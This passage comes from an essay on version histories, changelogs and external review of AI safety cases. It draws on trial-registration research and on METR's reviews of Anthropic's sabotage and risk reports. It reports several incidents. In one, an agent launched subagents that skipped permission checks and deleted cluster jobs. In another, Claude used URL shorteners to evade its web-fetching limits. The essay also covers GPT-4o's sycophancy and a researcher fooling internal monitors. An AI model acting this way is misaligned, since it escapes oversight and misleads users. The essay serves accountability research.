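In *Peer Reviewed Evaluation of Registered End Points of Randomized Trials*, Jones, Adams and colleagues tested whether it helps to give reviewers the same information before publication. Reviewers at 13 medical journals received a sheet with the trial's registration dates and registered primary outcomes, which editors could also see. Among the articles these journals went on to publish, 40% of those reviewed with the sheet had a primary outcome that matched one clearly registered in advance, compared with 38% of those reviewed without it. The study was too small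 to rule out a modest benefit, but it gives no reason to think that reviewers will act on a discrepancy just because they have been shown the old claim. In a safety case review, the office should therefore ask reviewers directly whether each changed claim is justified, and publish their answers.

It is harder to tell whether ordinary readers look at any of this. eLife reports that views of its assessments doubled after it moved them above the abstract, so many readers had evidently been missing them. UKPLab's *F1000RD Corpus Repository* uses F1000Research's public files to link reviewers' comments to passages in the articles and to align successive versions. UKPLab did this to develop software that helps editors, but the same links would help an auditor find out what happened to a particular objection.

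### Changes that nobody announces

Registries work because they keep the old entry. A journal's website often has only the current text of an article, and some publishers change that text without telling anyone. Aquarius and colleagues gathered 131 articles that had been changed this way, which they call stealth corrections. They noticed some of the changes themselves and found others through PubPeer, a website where readers discuss published papers, and through the social media accounts of people who look for problems in scientific articles.

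*Academ-AI* (2024) gives several examples involving the phrase "Regenerate response", the label on a ChatGPT button that some authors had copied into their articles along with the chatbot's text. In an article by Rini and colleagues, the phrase disappeared without a correction notice. By September 27, 2024, the article had a new statement that the author had used AI only for proofreading. By November 20, that statement had disappeared too. A reader who first saw the article in December would have had no sign that it had ever contained the phrase or the statement.

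In another case the publisher did add a note, but described the edits only as "minor changes" that did not affect the article's academic content. Readers had to trust this description. A developer could attach the same note to a safety case after raising a limit from 8 to 12.

Readers caught these edits because they had seen the earlier text and went back to the page. For an article by Akhter and colleagues, readers could establish only that the phrase was removed between July 27 and September 19, 2023. This kind of detection works best for odd phrases that people remember or can search for. A changed number in the middle of a long document would be much easier to miss, so the 131 articles are weak evidence of how common silent edits are.

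Publishers can also leave gaps unintentionally. In the BMJ's posting trial, the journal accepted 50 papers whose reviewers expected their reviews to be published, but it had posted the complete history of only 32 when van Rooyen and colleagues reported their results. Even a journal running an experiment on openness did not produce a complete record, so an AI developer with a busier release schedule may struggle to do so too.

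### Registering a safety test in advance

The most useful idea to borrow from medicine may be to fix a claim before the evidence comes in. In the chat assistant's record, version 3 shows that the retrained model solved 10 break-ins and that the company raised its limit from 8 to 12, but not which happened first. The change may be defensible if the company raised the limit in June for a good reason and ran the test in July, but if it ran the test first, it moved the limit to get the answer it wanted.

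An entry made in a public register before the test would show that the outcome was defined first. Ying and colleagues describe a trial outcome using five elements. Most of these have a counterpart in a safety test, which also needs a limit.

| Element | Clinical trial | Chat assistant, sub-claim A |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | Pain | Guiding an attack on a well-defended network |
| Measurement | 100-point questionnaire | 40 practice break-ins |
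| Metric | Change since the start | Solved or not |
| Aggregation | Average | Number solved |
| Time | After 12 weeks | Two hours for each break-in |
| Limit | Not one of the five elements | 8 |

With such an entry, a reader could see that version 2 changed the time because a reviewer had asked for a longer test, and that version 3 changed the limit. If publishing the details would help attackers, the company could deposit the full entry privately and publish only its date and the limit.

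This kind of check depends on a settled format. The COMPare team could count missing outcomes because medical researchers agree fairly well on what an outcome is. AI developers have no such agreement on what a safety case should list, so each would at first need its own list of entries. Some claims may never fit in a list, such as the assumption that two kinds of attack cover the whole risk. A critic would have to read the text to find changes to those claims.

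### Where medicine is a poor guide

Many of medicine's results depend on having hundreds or thousands of cases. Researchers could then calculate that authors fixed 55% of criticized items, or that primary outcomes changed in 48% of industry-funded drug trials. Frontier developers together publish perhaps a few dozen major safety documents a year, so it would take a long time to establish whether reviews improve them. But a small team could read every one. A full audit of trial registries is impractical at 27 minutes per entry, and a safety case would take far longer to check, but there are far fewer documents to get through.

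AI safety also lacks medicine's supply of reviewers. Wellcome's platform had to approach 11 people on average to get one article through review. Medicine has enough reviewers for that, but 11 people might be most of those qualified to judge a particular claim about a frontier model. Even a small rise in refusals, like the one in the BMJ's naming trial, could leave a safety case without a reviewer, so the office would probably have to pay its reviewers.

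Finally, nearly all of these findings come from journals with editors who are independent of the authors. The COMPare letters show that even independent editors may defend an article because they published it. A developer that hosted its own safety case would have even more reason to refuse a critical letter. The office that runs the reviews should therefore decide whether to publish outsiders' complaints. It could check a letter for dangerous details and obvious errors, give the developer two weeks to reply, and then post the letter beside the version it criticizes, with or without the reply.

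## What AI developers' revision records show so far

Anthropic offers the best evidence so far on whether versions and reviews work for AI safety arguments. METR has twice reviewed both the original and revised versions of an Anthropic report, and published both reviews each time. Readers can follow an objection from the passage that prompted it to METR's final verdict, but they can't read the revised passage that satisfied METR because Anthropic does not appear to have published either revision.

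### The sabotage report and its two reviews

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 is effectively a safety case, though it is not called one. Anthropic argues that the model is very unlikely to act on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe, such as by corrupting safety research. It makes four general claims about the model, then considers eight ways the model could cause harm.

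| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| February 10 | Anthropic publishes the report with some passages redacted |
| February 11 | METR receives the unredacted text and begins its review |
| February 25 | METR sends Anthropic a draft review |
| March 3 | Anthropic sends METR a revised report |
| March 4 | METR gives Anthropic both reviews to check before publication |
| March 12 | METR publishes both reviews |

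METR calls the text it received on February 11, 2026, a draft, but Anthropic had published the redacted version the day before, so readers could compare METR's objections with the text itself. For its 2025 pilot report, Anthropic made its edits before publication, so the public saw only the edited version.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers the February text, and a second *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers the March text. METR calls an objection "significant" if it leaves meaningful doubt about a claim without affecting the main conclusion, and "minor" if it is very unlikely to change that conclusion.

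| Objections | February text | March text |
|---|---|---|
| Significant | 8 | 6 |
| Minor | 15 | 9 |
| Settled in private correspondence | 3 | 2 |

Anthropic's revision therefore removed 8 of the 23 open objections (35%) within six days of METR's draft. That is below the 55% in Ramirez and colleagues' medical study, where authors had to satisfy editors. METR reaches the same overall conclusion in both reviews. It agrees with Anthropic that the risk is "very low but not negligible", but would be less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

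One of the two significant objections that disappeared was about where dangerous goals might come from. In the February text, Anthropic argued that its training gave the model little incentive to develop such goals. The main route it could foresee was reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks and may learn to cheat for more. METR replied that dangerous goals could also arise earlier in training, when the model learns to predict text or imitate example answers. METR only "mostly" agreed with Anthropic's first claim, that its standard training is unlikely to produce a model with dangerous goals, and found significant issues in the reasoning for it.

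In its second review, METR no longer raises the objection. It rates the reasoning "sufficient" and agrees with the claim, which is worded the same in both reviews. So Anthropic evidently changed the support for the claim but not the claim itself. It might have added evidence about the earlier stages of training, deleted the sentence about the main route, or admitted that other routes exist and explained why they matter less. New evidence would strengthen the argument, while a deletion might only make it harder to criticize. Readers can see the original passage, the objection and both verdicts, but they can't tell which change Anthropic made.

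Readers of the HIV article at F1000Research had both the reviews and the new versions. Here they have only the reviews.

METR published a list of the nine issues it removed, which is more than most reviewers do, but the list doesn't cover every change. In the first review, METR asked for empirical evidence for Anthropic's view that Opus 4.6 was too similar to its predecessor, Opus 4.5, to have very different goals. That request is missing from the second review and from the list. METR also softened its conclusion that the changes in scale and training between the two models "are" significant enough to weaken Anthropic's argument, writing "are plausibly" in the second review.

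METR discloses that it updated the text of a few remaining issues that Anthropic had partly resolved, and that it rephrased one minor issue during Anthropic's publication review to reveal less about these same changes in scale and training. Reviews need redlines too, since a reader can't tell whether METR softened its wording because Anthropic had improved the argument or for some other reason.

The other significant objection that METR removed was about the capabilities a model would need for sabotage. METR had asked Anthropic to state these more clearly, ideally as claims that a test could prove wrong. METR lists the objection as removed in its second review, but in the summary it still criticizes a "relative lack of falsifiable predictions" about what the model can do. Perhaps Anthropic improved the two sections METR had named without fixing the general problem. A reader who had the March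 text could check this in a few minutes.

### Sixteen people and a missing answer

METR's second project concerned five pages of the February 2026 Risk Report. In them, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research, because the model could not yet replace even an entry-level researcher at the company. AI that could do the work of whole research teams might accelerate weapons development, or AI development itself, beyond anyone's ability to manage it.

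Anthropic's tests could no longer rule out that the model was equivalent to an entry-level researcher. On one set of research tasks, Anthropic had decided that a score below 0.6 would rule this out, and the model scored 0.613. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. It asked them whether better tools and supporting software could turn the model into a drop-in replacement for such a researcher within three months. It wrote in the Risk Report that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

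METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains how Anthropic arrived at "none". Five people had at first answered differently. Three thought a replacement was likely, and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic contacted all five and concluded that they had either been forecasting an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection. One of them never directly answered the question again, but Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different" and counted the answer as a no.

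| | Unlikely (under 50%) | Likely or already possible | No direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | 11 | 5 | 0 |
| After Anthropic's follow-up | 15 | 0 | 1 |
| As the Risk Report presents them | 16 | 0 | 0 |

One missing answer out of 16 matters more here than it would in most surveys, because the survey was the main evidence and Anthropic followed up only with the people whose answers implied more risk. METR thought following up this way could push people toward reassuring answers, although it saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received.

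METR's more basic complaint was that the lowest answer available, "unlikely", covered anything under 50%. If all 16 respondents had put the chance at 45%, Anthropic could have reported the same result. METR suggested adding an option for less than 1% or letting respondents write in a number. It also criticized the survey's framing because one table asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months.

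METR again wrote two reviews, but this time it had no revised report to read. On April 27 it sent Anthropic an original review of the existing text and an "updated" review of the text it expected Anthropic to write. In the updated review, METR removed the significant objection about the missing answer because it expected Anthropic to disclose that answer. It also removed a minor objection about the missing word "modest". The survey had asked about modest improvements to the supporting software, but the Risk Report left the word out, which made the result sound slightly stronger.

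In the updated review, METR therefore approves sentences that Anthropic had not yet published. METR writes in the summary that it "did not have any issues" with how Anthropic presented the evidence, and only a footnote explains that this assumes a future correction. Someone who went from the summary to the Risk Report would find the uncorrected sentence, apparently approved by METR. METR does tell readers to prefer the original review, and it concludes in both reviews that the evidence in the report is inadequate. It would still have been safer to publish the updated review after the correction.

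The survey also exposed an error in METR's own record. METR wrote in its two March reviews that all five people changed their answers to negative ones after the follow-up, but by May it knew that one of them had not. Anyone who cites the March reviews on this point will repeat the error, so a reviewer's report needs a link to later corrections, just as a safety case does.

### Did Anthropic publish the revisions?

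METR said that both public reports would change. It expected the revised sabotage report to resemble the March 3 text, and the revised section on automated research to include changes like those it had anticipated. It said it would publish a further review if the final wording affected its opinions.

There is no sign that either revision appeared. A copy of METR's page (METR, 2026) stored on July 17, more than four months after the paired reviews came out, still describes the new sabotage report as expected. A November 13 copy of Anthropic's web page for safety framework updates and risk report announcements includes the original sabotage report and the August Risk Report, but neither of the promised revisions.

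This isn't proof, because Anthropic could have replaced either file at its old address without announcing it. Its promise to log changes on that page covers the framework but not the risk reports. Its April risk update for Claude Mythos Preview does contain a changelog, so the company knows how to record such changes.

Anthropic might also have carried some of the changes into its August report. They would be hard to recognize there, because the argument about misalignment now has eight numbered claims instead of the four in the February report. A developer that reorganizes its argument should publish a short table matching old claims to new ones, so that readers can tell which new claims an objection to the old Claim 1 applies to.

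METR's own pages also change. METR (2026) states in the main text that it expects a revised section on automated research. In a copy stored on May 13, the same words are in a footnote, and neither copy mentions the move. The meaning is the same, but a reader of the May 13 copy is more likely to miss that the updated review describes a future text.

### What METR saw and what Anthropic could stop

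METR had access to much more than the public text. For the sabotage review, it received five passages that Anthropic had redacted, a draft critique by an internal team, and answers to more than two dozen questions. It had received similar material for the pilot, including unredacted sample data from Anthropic's alignment tests (METR, 2025).

METR judged the five redactions individually, as Anthropic now asks reviewers to do under its framework. It found that disclosing any of them would have some downside for Anthropic without telling the public much more about the risk, though it thought Anthropic could release part of one passage. Four were labeled "intellectual property protection", but METR said one of these contained no intellectual property and was instead commercially sensitive. This kind of review is a useful check because it can show readers that a label is slightly wrong without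 revealing the redacted text.

Anthropic's answers to METR's questions are a bigger gap in the public record. Some of them settled objections, but METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have included this information in the report. For example, Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 refused to help with AI safety research less often than earlier models. METR thought this meant little without an explanation. Anthropic explained the cause privately and METR marked the issue as resolved, but the public still doesn't know the cause.

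In one such case, Anthropic later added the missing information to the report. It had written that the model did too poorly on a test of rare, deliberate failures for the result to be of much use, but it didn't give the result. METR asked for it, learned privately that performance was low, and marked the issue as resolved. After Anthropic added information to the March 3 text, METR deleted the issue. Private answers should be added to the report in this way, but the March 3 text is itself private.

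Anthropic also had power over what METR could publish. Under a nondisclosure agreement, it reviewed all four of METR's documents before publication, mainly to remove sensitive information. METR was allowed to say whether any had been removed, and it reported one rephrased issue in the sabotage reviews and no redactions in the other documents. METR also disclosed that Anthropic could veto publication, and it hopes to limit future prepublication reviews to redactions.

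Anthropic did not use the veto. METR said publicly that Anthropic's evidence on automated research did not support its conclusion, so the two published reviews were neither unusually friendly nor watered down. A veto can still affect a review that nobody blocks, because the reviewer knows about it while writing. Anthropic allowed METR to say publicly that a review was under way, which offers some protection because people would have asked why if an announced review had never appeared.

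### The rules for the next review

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, 3.4, has stricter rules than the pilots had. Anthropic must disclose every redaction in a public risk report and aims to give a brief reason for each. For a formal external review, it will give reviewers a nearly complete text, with redactions only where the law or its own legal rights require them. Reviewers can take different sections as long as somebody covers each one. They must not have a financial interest in Anthropic and should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their income.

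Reviewers must keep confidential information secret but can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them, and the rules do not mention a veto. Anthropic will ask them to comment within 30 days. METR finished its sabotage reviews in 21 days but took 52 days to review the five pages on automated research, so reviewing a full risk report in 30 days would require a much larger team or several reviewers.

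Anthropic has to hold such a review only if the report meets two conditions. It must cover a model that Anthropic considers "highly capable", meaning the model has crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research. It must also be "significantly redacted", so that a reader of the public version couldn't meaningfully judge whether Anthropic was right. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of Anthropic's board, can request a review in other cases and must approve the reviewers.

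The rules do not require Anthropic to answer reviewers, revise the report or publish a revision. Anthropic could therefore follow every rule and still leave readers in the same position as after METR's March reviews. For the record to be complete, Anthropic would also have to promise to publish each revised section, with the changes marked, by a fixed date.

TheZvi (2026) writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust had not requested a review of the August report. The detailed responses to that report appear to come from commentators who had only the public text. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026) explains Anthropic's misalignment argument but omits the other two threats, which Anthropic treats less formally.

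Another commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), reads the report from a cybersecurity angle. Anthropic had given itself a worse rating for misalignment than in February, after a series of cyber incidents. The commentary points out that all of those incidents happened in a part of the service where monitoring sampled only 0.2% of activity, a pattern that a careful reader could notice without inside access.

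The same commentary is also limited by what the public text leaves out. A METR researcher spent three weeks trying to defeat Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. METR's *June 2026 Progress Report* (2026) adds that the researcher could disable or fool the monitors with modest effort, but that the monitors would have caught the attempt almost at once if they had also covered the researcher's notes. Anthropic describes some simple ways to disable the monitoring only in the private version of its report, to keep them out of search engines and training data. That seems sensible, but it means nobody outside can check whether the August rating properly accounts for those weaknesses.

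### A changelog that records capital letters

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 opens with a changelog that runs from February 6 to March 6. It includes edits as small as a change to the capitalization of footnotes. The changelog is excellent on test scores. It records that Anthropic lowered two scores on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, because of an improved method of detecting cheating.

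| Test setup | Old score | New score | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 83.97% | 83.73% | Anthropic marked 3 answers wrong because the model had reached them in unintended ways |
| Several agents | 86.81% | 86.57% | Of 11 such answers, 8 were still correct when Anthropic reran the problems without the leaks |

A reader can check that each setup lost three correct answers and that each score fell by 0.24 percentage points. Anthropic also discloses that it rechecked only the best single-agent setup.

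The February 10 entry lists a more important change below a 0.1-point correction to another score. Anthropic had committed to writing sabotage reports for "all future models" more capable than Opus 4.5, and changed this to "all future frontier models". The added word could exempt a smaller, cheaper model that is more capable than Opus 4.5 but not among the most capable of its time.

Anthropic says it changed the wording to match the original commitment, which it made in the system card for Opus 4.5. If so, it was correcting a misquotation and the commitment never changed. Readers of the log can check this by opening the older card. But on the same day, Anthropic described the commitment on its policy page as covering frontier models "clearly exceeding" Opus 4.5. "Clearly" leaves the company more room for judgment, and Anthropic doesn't explain in any entry which of the three wordings is binding.

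The log also has at least one gap. SHADE-Arena tests whether a model can carry out a suspicious side task without anyone noticing. Anthropic told METR privately that its experiments with the test had methodological problems, and that Opus 4.6 probably performs worse than the published results suggest. METR included this in both of its March reviews, which Anthropic received for checking on March 4. The March 6 changelog entry corrects the BrowseComp score by a quarter of a point but doesn't mention SHADE-Arena.

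The mistake probably made the model look more dangerous than it was, so Anthropic gained nothing by leaving it in. But the mistake made METR slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments. People who read only the system card had no reason to change their expectations.

Earlier versions of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) exist but are not easy to find. One, at a separate web address, has a changelog that ends on February 10. Anyone who compares it with the newer copy can see what Anthropic changed later without relying on its summary. Links from the newer copy to the older ones would give readers an archive, so they would not have to find earlier versions by chance.

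### Nine versions of a framework

Anthropic's best record is for its safety framework. It lists all nine versions on one page, from 1.0 in September 2023 to 3.4 in July 2026, each with the date it took effect. Five of the eight revisions have a redline. This is close to F1000Research's practice, except that there are no reviews. It is also more than the framework requires, which is only that Anthropic keep the current version online. Anthropic does promise to keep old versions of its safety roadmap, a separate list of goals, available.

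The three revisions without a redline are 2.0, 2.1 and 3.0. Version 3.0 replaced the whole text, so a redline would have been mostly struck-out paragraphs. But its changelog entry is also the least informative, with only two sentences that call it a "comprehensive rewrite" and link to an explanation elsewhere. The rewrite ended a central commitment of earlier versions, that Anthropic would reduce its own models' risks to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Under version 3.0, Anthropic recommends such measures for the whole industry but does not promise to follow them alone. The new policy's introduction explains this change candidly, but the changelog entry does not mention it.

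Anthropic logs changes to its policy both on a web page and in the policy itself, and the two logs don't always agree. On the web page, Anthropic describes two clarifications in version 3.1 and says that neither significantly changes the substance. In the policy's log, it adds a third item, on how it uses internal feedback on its risk reports, and acknowledges that the revised threshold for automated research involves "some substantive changes". A busy reader would probably choose the web page and miss both the third item and that acknowledgment.

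The October 2024 entry discloses more. Anthropic admitted that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and in the same revision it extended the deadline to six months to avoid rushed work. The extension may well have been sensible, but outsiders would want to know that a company had missed a limit and then relaxed it, and Anthropic reported both facts together.

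Even a good redline can fail to show how a change affects the rest of a document. On July 8, 2026, Anthropic again revised its threshold for automated research, clarifying that a model would not cross it if overall AI progress were steady or slowing, even if progress would have been far slower without AI tools. Anthropic's reason was that the threshold should capture the start of runaway acceleration. Both logs include the change, and the policy's log explains it well.

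The same threshold determines when Anthropic must hold an external review, but neither log includes this. When the company narrowed the definition of "highly capable", it also narrowed that duty, a week before the date its August report describes. Nothing in the record suggests that this was the purpose, but a reader of the redline would notice the effect only by remembering a definition from another section. A list of affected claims, like the one Kelly and McDermid's method produces, would have included the review rule.

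### Other developers

OpenAI published a different kind of record in August 2025 with gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone can download and modify. It had trained a version to be harmful, to estimate what a malicious user could do with the models, and asked outside experts, including METR, to criticize the method. In the model card, OpenAI reported that the experts made 22 recommendations and that it acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the experts considered most urgent. It also described the three urgent ones it declined.

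OpenAI's account shows what happened to each recommendation. METR's reviews of Anthropic can't do this, because METR can report only which of its own objections it has dropped. Listing the declined recommendations is also useful, since readers can judge whether each refusal was reasonable. But OpenAI itself decided what counted as one recommendation and whether it had acted on it, so readers would need the experts' own reports to check its count. The best record would combine a developer's list of decisions, like OpenAI's, with a reviewer's published verdicts, like METR's.

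OpenAI has also publicly corrected a system card, giving a date and a reason for GPT-6 Astra's new medical scores, much as Anthropic did for BrowseComp. Under its policy, Google DeepMind takes revisions fairly seriously internally but does not guarantee that outsiders will see them.

For Google and Meta, the most substantial outside assessment in this comparison is METR's pilot of February and March 2026, which also covered Anthropic and OpenAI. METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. According to METR's summary, reposted in Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report* (2026), METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies could decide which of their private evidence METR disclosed, but they had no editorial control over the public report. In this respect, the pilot was more independent than METR's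 reviews for Anthropic, where the company held a veto. However, the pilot did not review successive versions, so it can't show how any of the four companies changed its argument.

xAI is not among the four participants. This says little about xAI, because a company might have been able to take part without leaving a trace. According to URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), a machine-written summary of METR's report, any company could leave at any point and METR would treat it as never having taken part. If that is right, the public can't tell whether xAI refused, left or never received an invitation. Such a rule probably made it easier to recruit companies for a first attempt. In a regular system of review it would be a serious flaw, since the developers with the most to hide would be the likeliest to leave.

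### The seven questions applied

The table applies the test from the opening section to Anthropic's three main records. METR's reviews count as part of the record for the two February risk documents.

| Question | Safety framework | Opus 4.6 system card | February risk documents and METR's reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does every version stay available? | Yes, since 2023 | Partly: an earlier copy exists at a separate address | No: both reviews of each text are public, but the promised revisions do not appear to be |
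| Does each version carry its own date? | Yes | Partly: entries have dates, but the cover still has only "February 2026" | Partly: METR dates the texts it reviewed |
| Can a reader see the change? | Mostly: five redlines for eight revisions | Mostly: the log often quotes old and new wording | No: METR lists most of the objections it dropped, but not Anthropic's new wording |
| Does the developer give the reason? | Usually, though the two logs can differ | Usually for scores | No: only METR explains what it expected to change |
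| Does each review identify its version? | No reviews in the record | No versioned reviews in the record | Yes, but one review covers a text that Anthropic had not yet published |
| Does the record identify the deployed system? | Not its purpose | Partly: it names the model and normally tests the final version | Partly: some of the survey's answers drew on earlier versions of the model |
| Would anyone notice an alteration or omission? | Probably, from the numbered list | Only with a saved copy | METR's promise of a revision makes its absence visible |

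Anthropic keeps its most complete revision history for the framework, which sets the rules, and its least complete for the arguments that its models are safe under those rules. An auditor would want nearly the opposite. Anthropic could close much of the gap by publishing the March 3 sabotage report, with the same kind of redactions as before, and a corrected page on the survey. The correction would need to change "none of the participants" to fifteen of the sixteen and restore the word "modest".

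## Whether a document version can be matched to the model in service

With those two texts, readers could finally see how Anthropic answered METR, but they still couldn't tell whether either text described the system customers were using.

### What can change under one name

The table lists seven parts of the invented chat assistant that the company could change without renaming the assistant or revising its safety case.

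| Part | Example of a change | Can outsiders see it? | What it could undermine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The company retrains the model to be friendlier | Sometimes, by comparing answers over time | A: assistant cannot guide an attack on a well-defended network |
| System instructions | It deletes an instruction to refuse certain questions | Sometimes, from the answers | Any test result that depends on refusals |
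| Filters | The filter reads less of each conversation | Only on their own accounts | B1: filter blocks at least 97% |
| Tools | The assistant can now run code | Usually, but not the limits on the tool | A, if the company tested the model without the tool |
| Monitoring | Nobody counts blocked requests on weekends | No | B2: suspension after five blocked requests |
| Serving software | Faster software introduces small errors | Rarely, and only statistically | Every test result from the old software |
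| Permitted users | Contractors get access without the filter | Only if the company announces it | B3: filter runs on every product |

One name can also cover several systems at once. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic separately assessed a version of Claude Opus 4.6 "with reduced refusals" and a government version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. A reader who knows only that "Opus 4.6" passed a test can't tell whether the result applies to the version that refuses less.

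Instructions can remain in effect after the situation they were written for has changed. TheZvi describes an incident from Anthropic's August report in which an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computer cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents, which skipped the usual permission checks because of old instructions, and nobody was monitoring them. Staff found out when the agent accidentally deleted other jobs on the cluster.

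A model may get around the limits on its tools. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) includes cases in which Claude used URL-shortening services to evade limits in its web-fetching tool. Anthropic says these cases had minimal impact. But a safety case that relied on those limits would have been wrong even though the company had not changed the tool.

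### Two cases from 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and the model began to flatter users and endorse their doubtful ideas. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explains that it changed the system instructions late on April 27 to limit the damage, then spent about a day, starting on April 28, restoring the earlier model. In less than a week, people using "GPT-4o" had the old weights, the new weights, the new weights with different instructions, and the old weights again.

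OpenAI's pre-release checks included no specific test for sycophancy. Users noticed the problem because flattery is obvious in ordinary conversation. They would have been much less likely to notice a filter's block rate for harmful requests falling from 98% to 92%.

*A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults in how Anthropic ran its models later that year, in August and September. None involved the weights. One sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. This affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first, and 16% in the worst hour of August 31, after a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the third could make the software miss the most probable next word. Anthropic's own tests did not detect the decline that users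 were complaining about.

Both cases show that a developer can publish accurate test results for a model and then, without realizing it at first, serve something that behaves differently. Neither company was hiding a false safety claim.

### Eleven months without the filters

The clearest case of a safety document not matching the service involves Anthropic's bioweapon filters. Anthropic uses these filters, which it calls classifiers, to block requests for help with biological weapons, and it first deployed models with them in May 2025. The Next Web reports that from then until April 2026, the filters did not run on any traffic through Anthropic's human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models or rate their answers.

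The cause was a flag meant only for internal use. It turned off both the filters and the logging that would have sent suspicious exchanges to reviewers. About 50,000 people had this access, and most could hold open-ended conversations. Outside vendors had vetted these people, and Anthropic now says that many of the vendors could not have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers it worries about.

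| Date | What the public record said | What was true |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic's first models with the filters were in service | The filters were off for all contractor traffic |
| February 2026 | The filters were among the protections; risk "very low but not negligible" | The gap was about nine months old |
| April 2026 | Nothing about the gap | The gap ended |
| August 14, 2026 | The gap had existed, and the risk in February had been "low" | The gap had been closed for at least three and a half months |

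The February report also listed "manual vetting of users with classifier guard exemptions" among Anthropic's protections. That may have been accurate for customers who had applied for an exemption, but about 50,000 other people had an exemption that Anthropic had never listed. Anthropic now writes that the report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface".

This revision falls under the discovery of an error, one of the six reasons for revising a safety case. The February rating was already wrong when Anthropic published it, although Anthropic didn't know. This correction to a past rating for chemical and biological weapons is easy to confuse with the report's worse rating for current misalignment risk, which also went from "very low" to "low", as Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reports.

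Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk. It had Claude Sonnet 5 check everything the contractors had typed, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these. Of the other 440, 378 came from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to get harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

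This is good evidence about the 62 but weaker evidence about the 378. Even if none of the 30 sampled transcripts showed misuse, there could still be about 35 bad ones among the 378, at the 95% confidence level. Anthropic also concedes that an attacker could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. Such a person would therefore have been hardest to recognize in the 378, yet staff left 348 of them unread, although reading them would not have taken long.

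### What linked versions would have shown

During the gap, a linked version history would have shown nothing wrong. Every version would have listed the filters among the safeguards, and no redline would have marked a change, because the filters had been off for contractors since Anthropic first deployed them. A log of software changes would probably have been just as uninformative, unless somebody had asked what the flag did.

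Anthropic's careful changelogs also did not help match a document version to the model in service. According to the changelog in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the company caught a misattributed quotation within a day of the card's date in April. That same month, it ended an eleven-month gap in its filters.

A second incident that April did involve a change. According to The Next Web, a few contractors exploited a flaw to get an API key, a credential that lets software use a model directly. The key gave them access to models outside their assigned work for several weeks. For about two of those weeks, they could use Mythos Preview without the biological filters. Anthropic shut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it from an outside tip. A version history would have missed this too, since nobody at Anthropic had decided to change anything.

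Linked versions would have been useful from August 14 because Anthropic corrected the February rating in a different document. Someone who opened only the February report would read "very low" and not see the correction. A notice on that report, like those on old versions at F1000Research, could give the new rating for non-novel biological and chemical weapons ("low"), the date of the correction, and a link to the explanation.

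The correction also matters to people who never relied on the rating. Anthropic says the discovery raised its estimate of the likelihood of "other, similar issues unknown to us". Readers deciding how far to trust the list of safeguards in the next risk report should know that the first list had a large gap.

### How late an accurate report can be

For its August report, Anthropic used all 30 days that its policy allows between the coverage date and publication, from July 15 to August 14. If Anthropic had turned off a safeguard on July 16 and then waited the maximum six months to publish its next report, on February 14, 2027, the public would learn of the change 213 days after it happened, even though Anthropic had met every deadline.

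The wording of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy could mislead a reader about which date a report describes. Anthropic lists coverage dates among the rules it changed between the February and August reports, but the current policy's introduction still promises information on the company's models "at the time of publication", which could be a month later than the date the report describes.

The policy also provides for updates outside the regular schedule. If Anthropic publicly deploys a model that is significantly more capable than those it has already analyzed, it must analyze that model's risks separately. It must do the same within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. Both rules apply to new models. When a safeguard on an existing model fails, Anthropic must report noteworthy deviations from its stated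 practice, but it can generally wait until the next risk report.

Anthropic disclosed another issue much faster. On July 23, 2026, it began reviewing transcripts of cybersecurity tests, found that models may have reached the internet, and stopped all such tests the same day. These tests ran without the filters and monitoring that its public products have. Anthropic published an account on July 30, a week after starting the review. By comparison, it disclosed the filter gap 106 to 135 days after closing it, depending on the closing date in April.

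A good rule would be to publish a short notice within 30 days of discovering that a safeguard named in the current report isn't working, or as soon as the repair makes disclosure safe. If Anthropic discovered the filter gap in April, it would have had to disclose the gap by the end of May. The notice wouldn't need a new risk rating, which takes longer to work out.

Information from after the coverage date also complicates a report. Anthropic attributes its higher misalignment rating to "recent incident disclosures", which presumably include the July 30 account of a problem it found eight days after the coverage date. It also disclosed that after July 15 it found material in its training data that it had meant to exclude. Including such news is sensible, but Anthropic does not promise that the later information is complete, so readers can't assume that nothing else went wrong between July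 15 and August 14.

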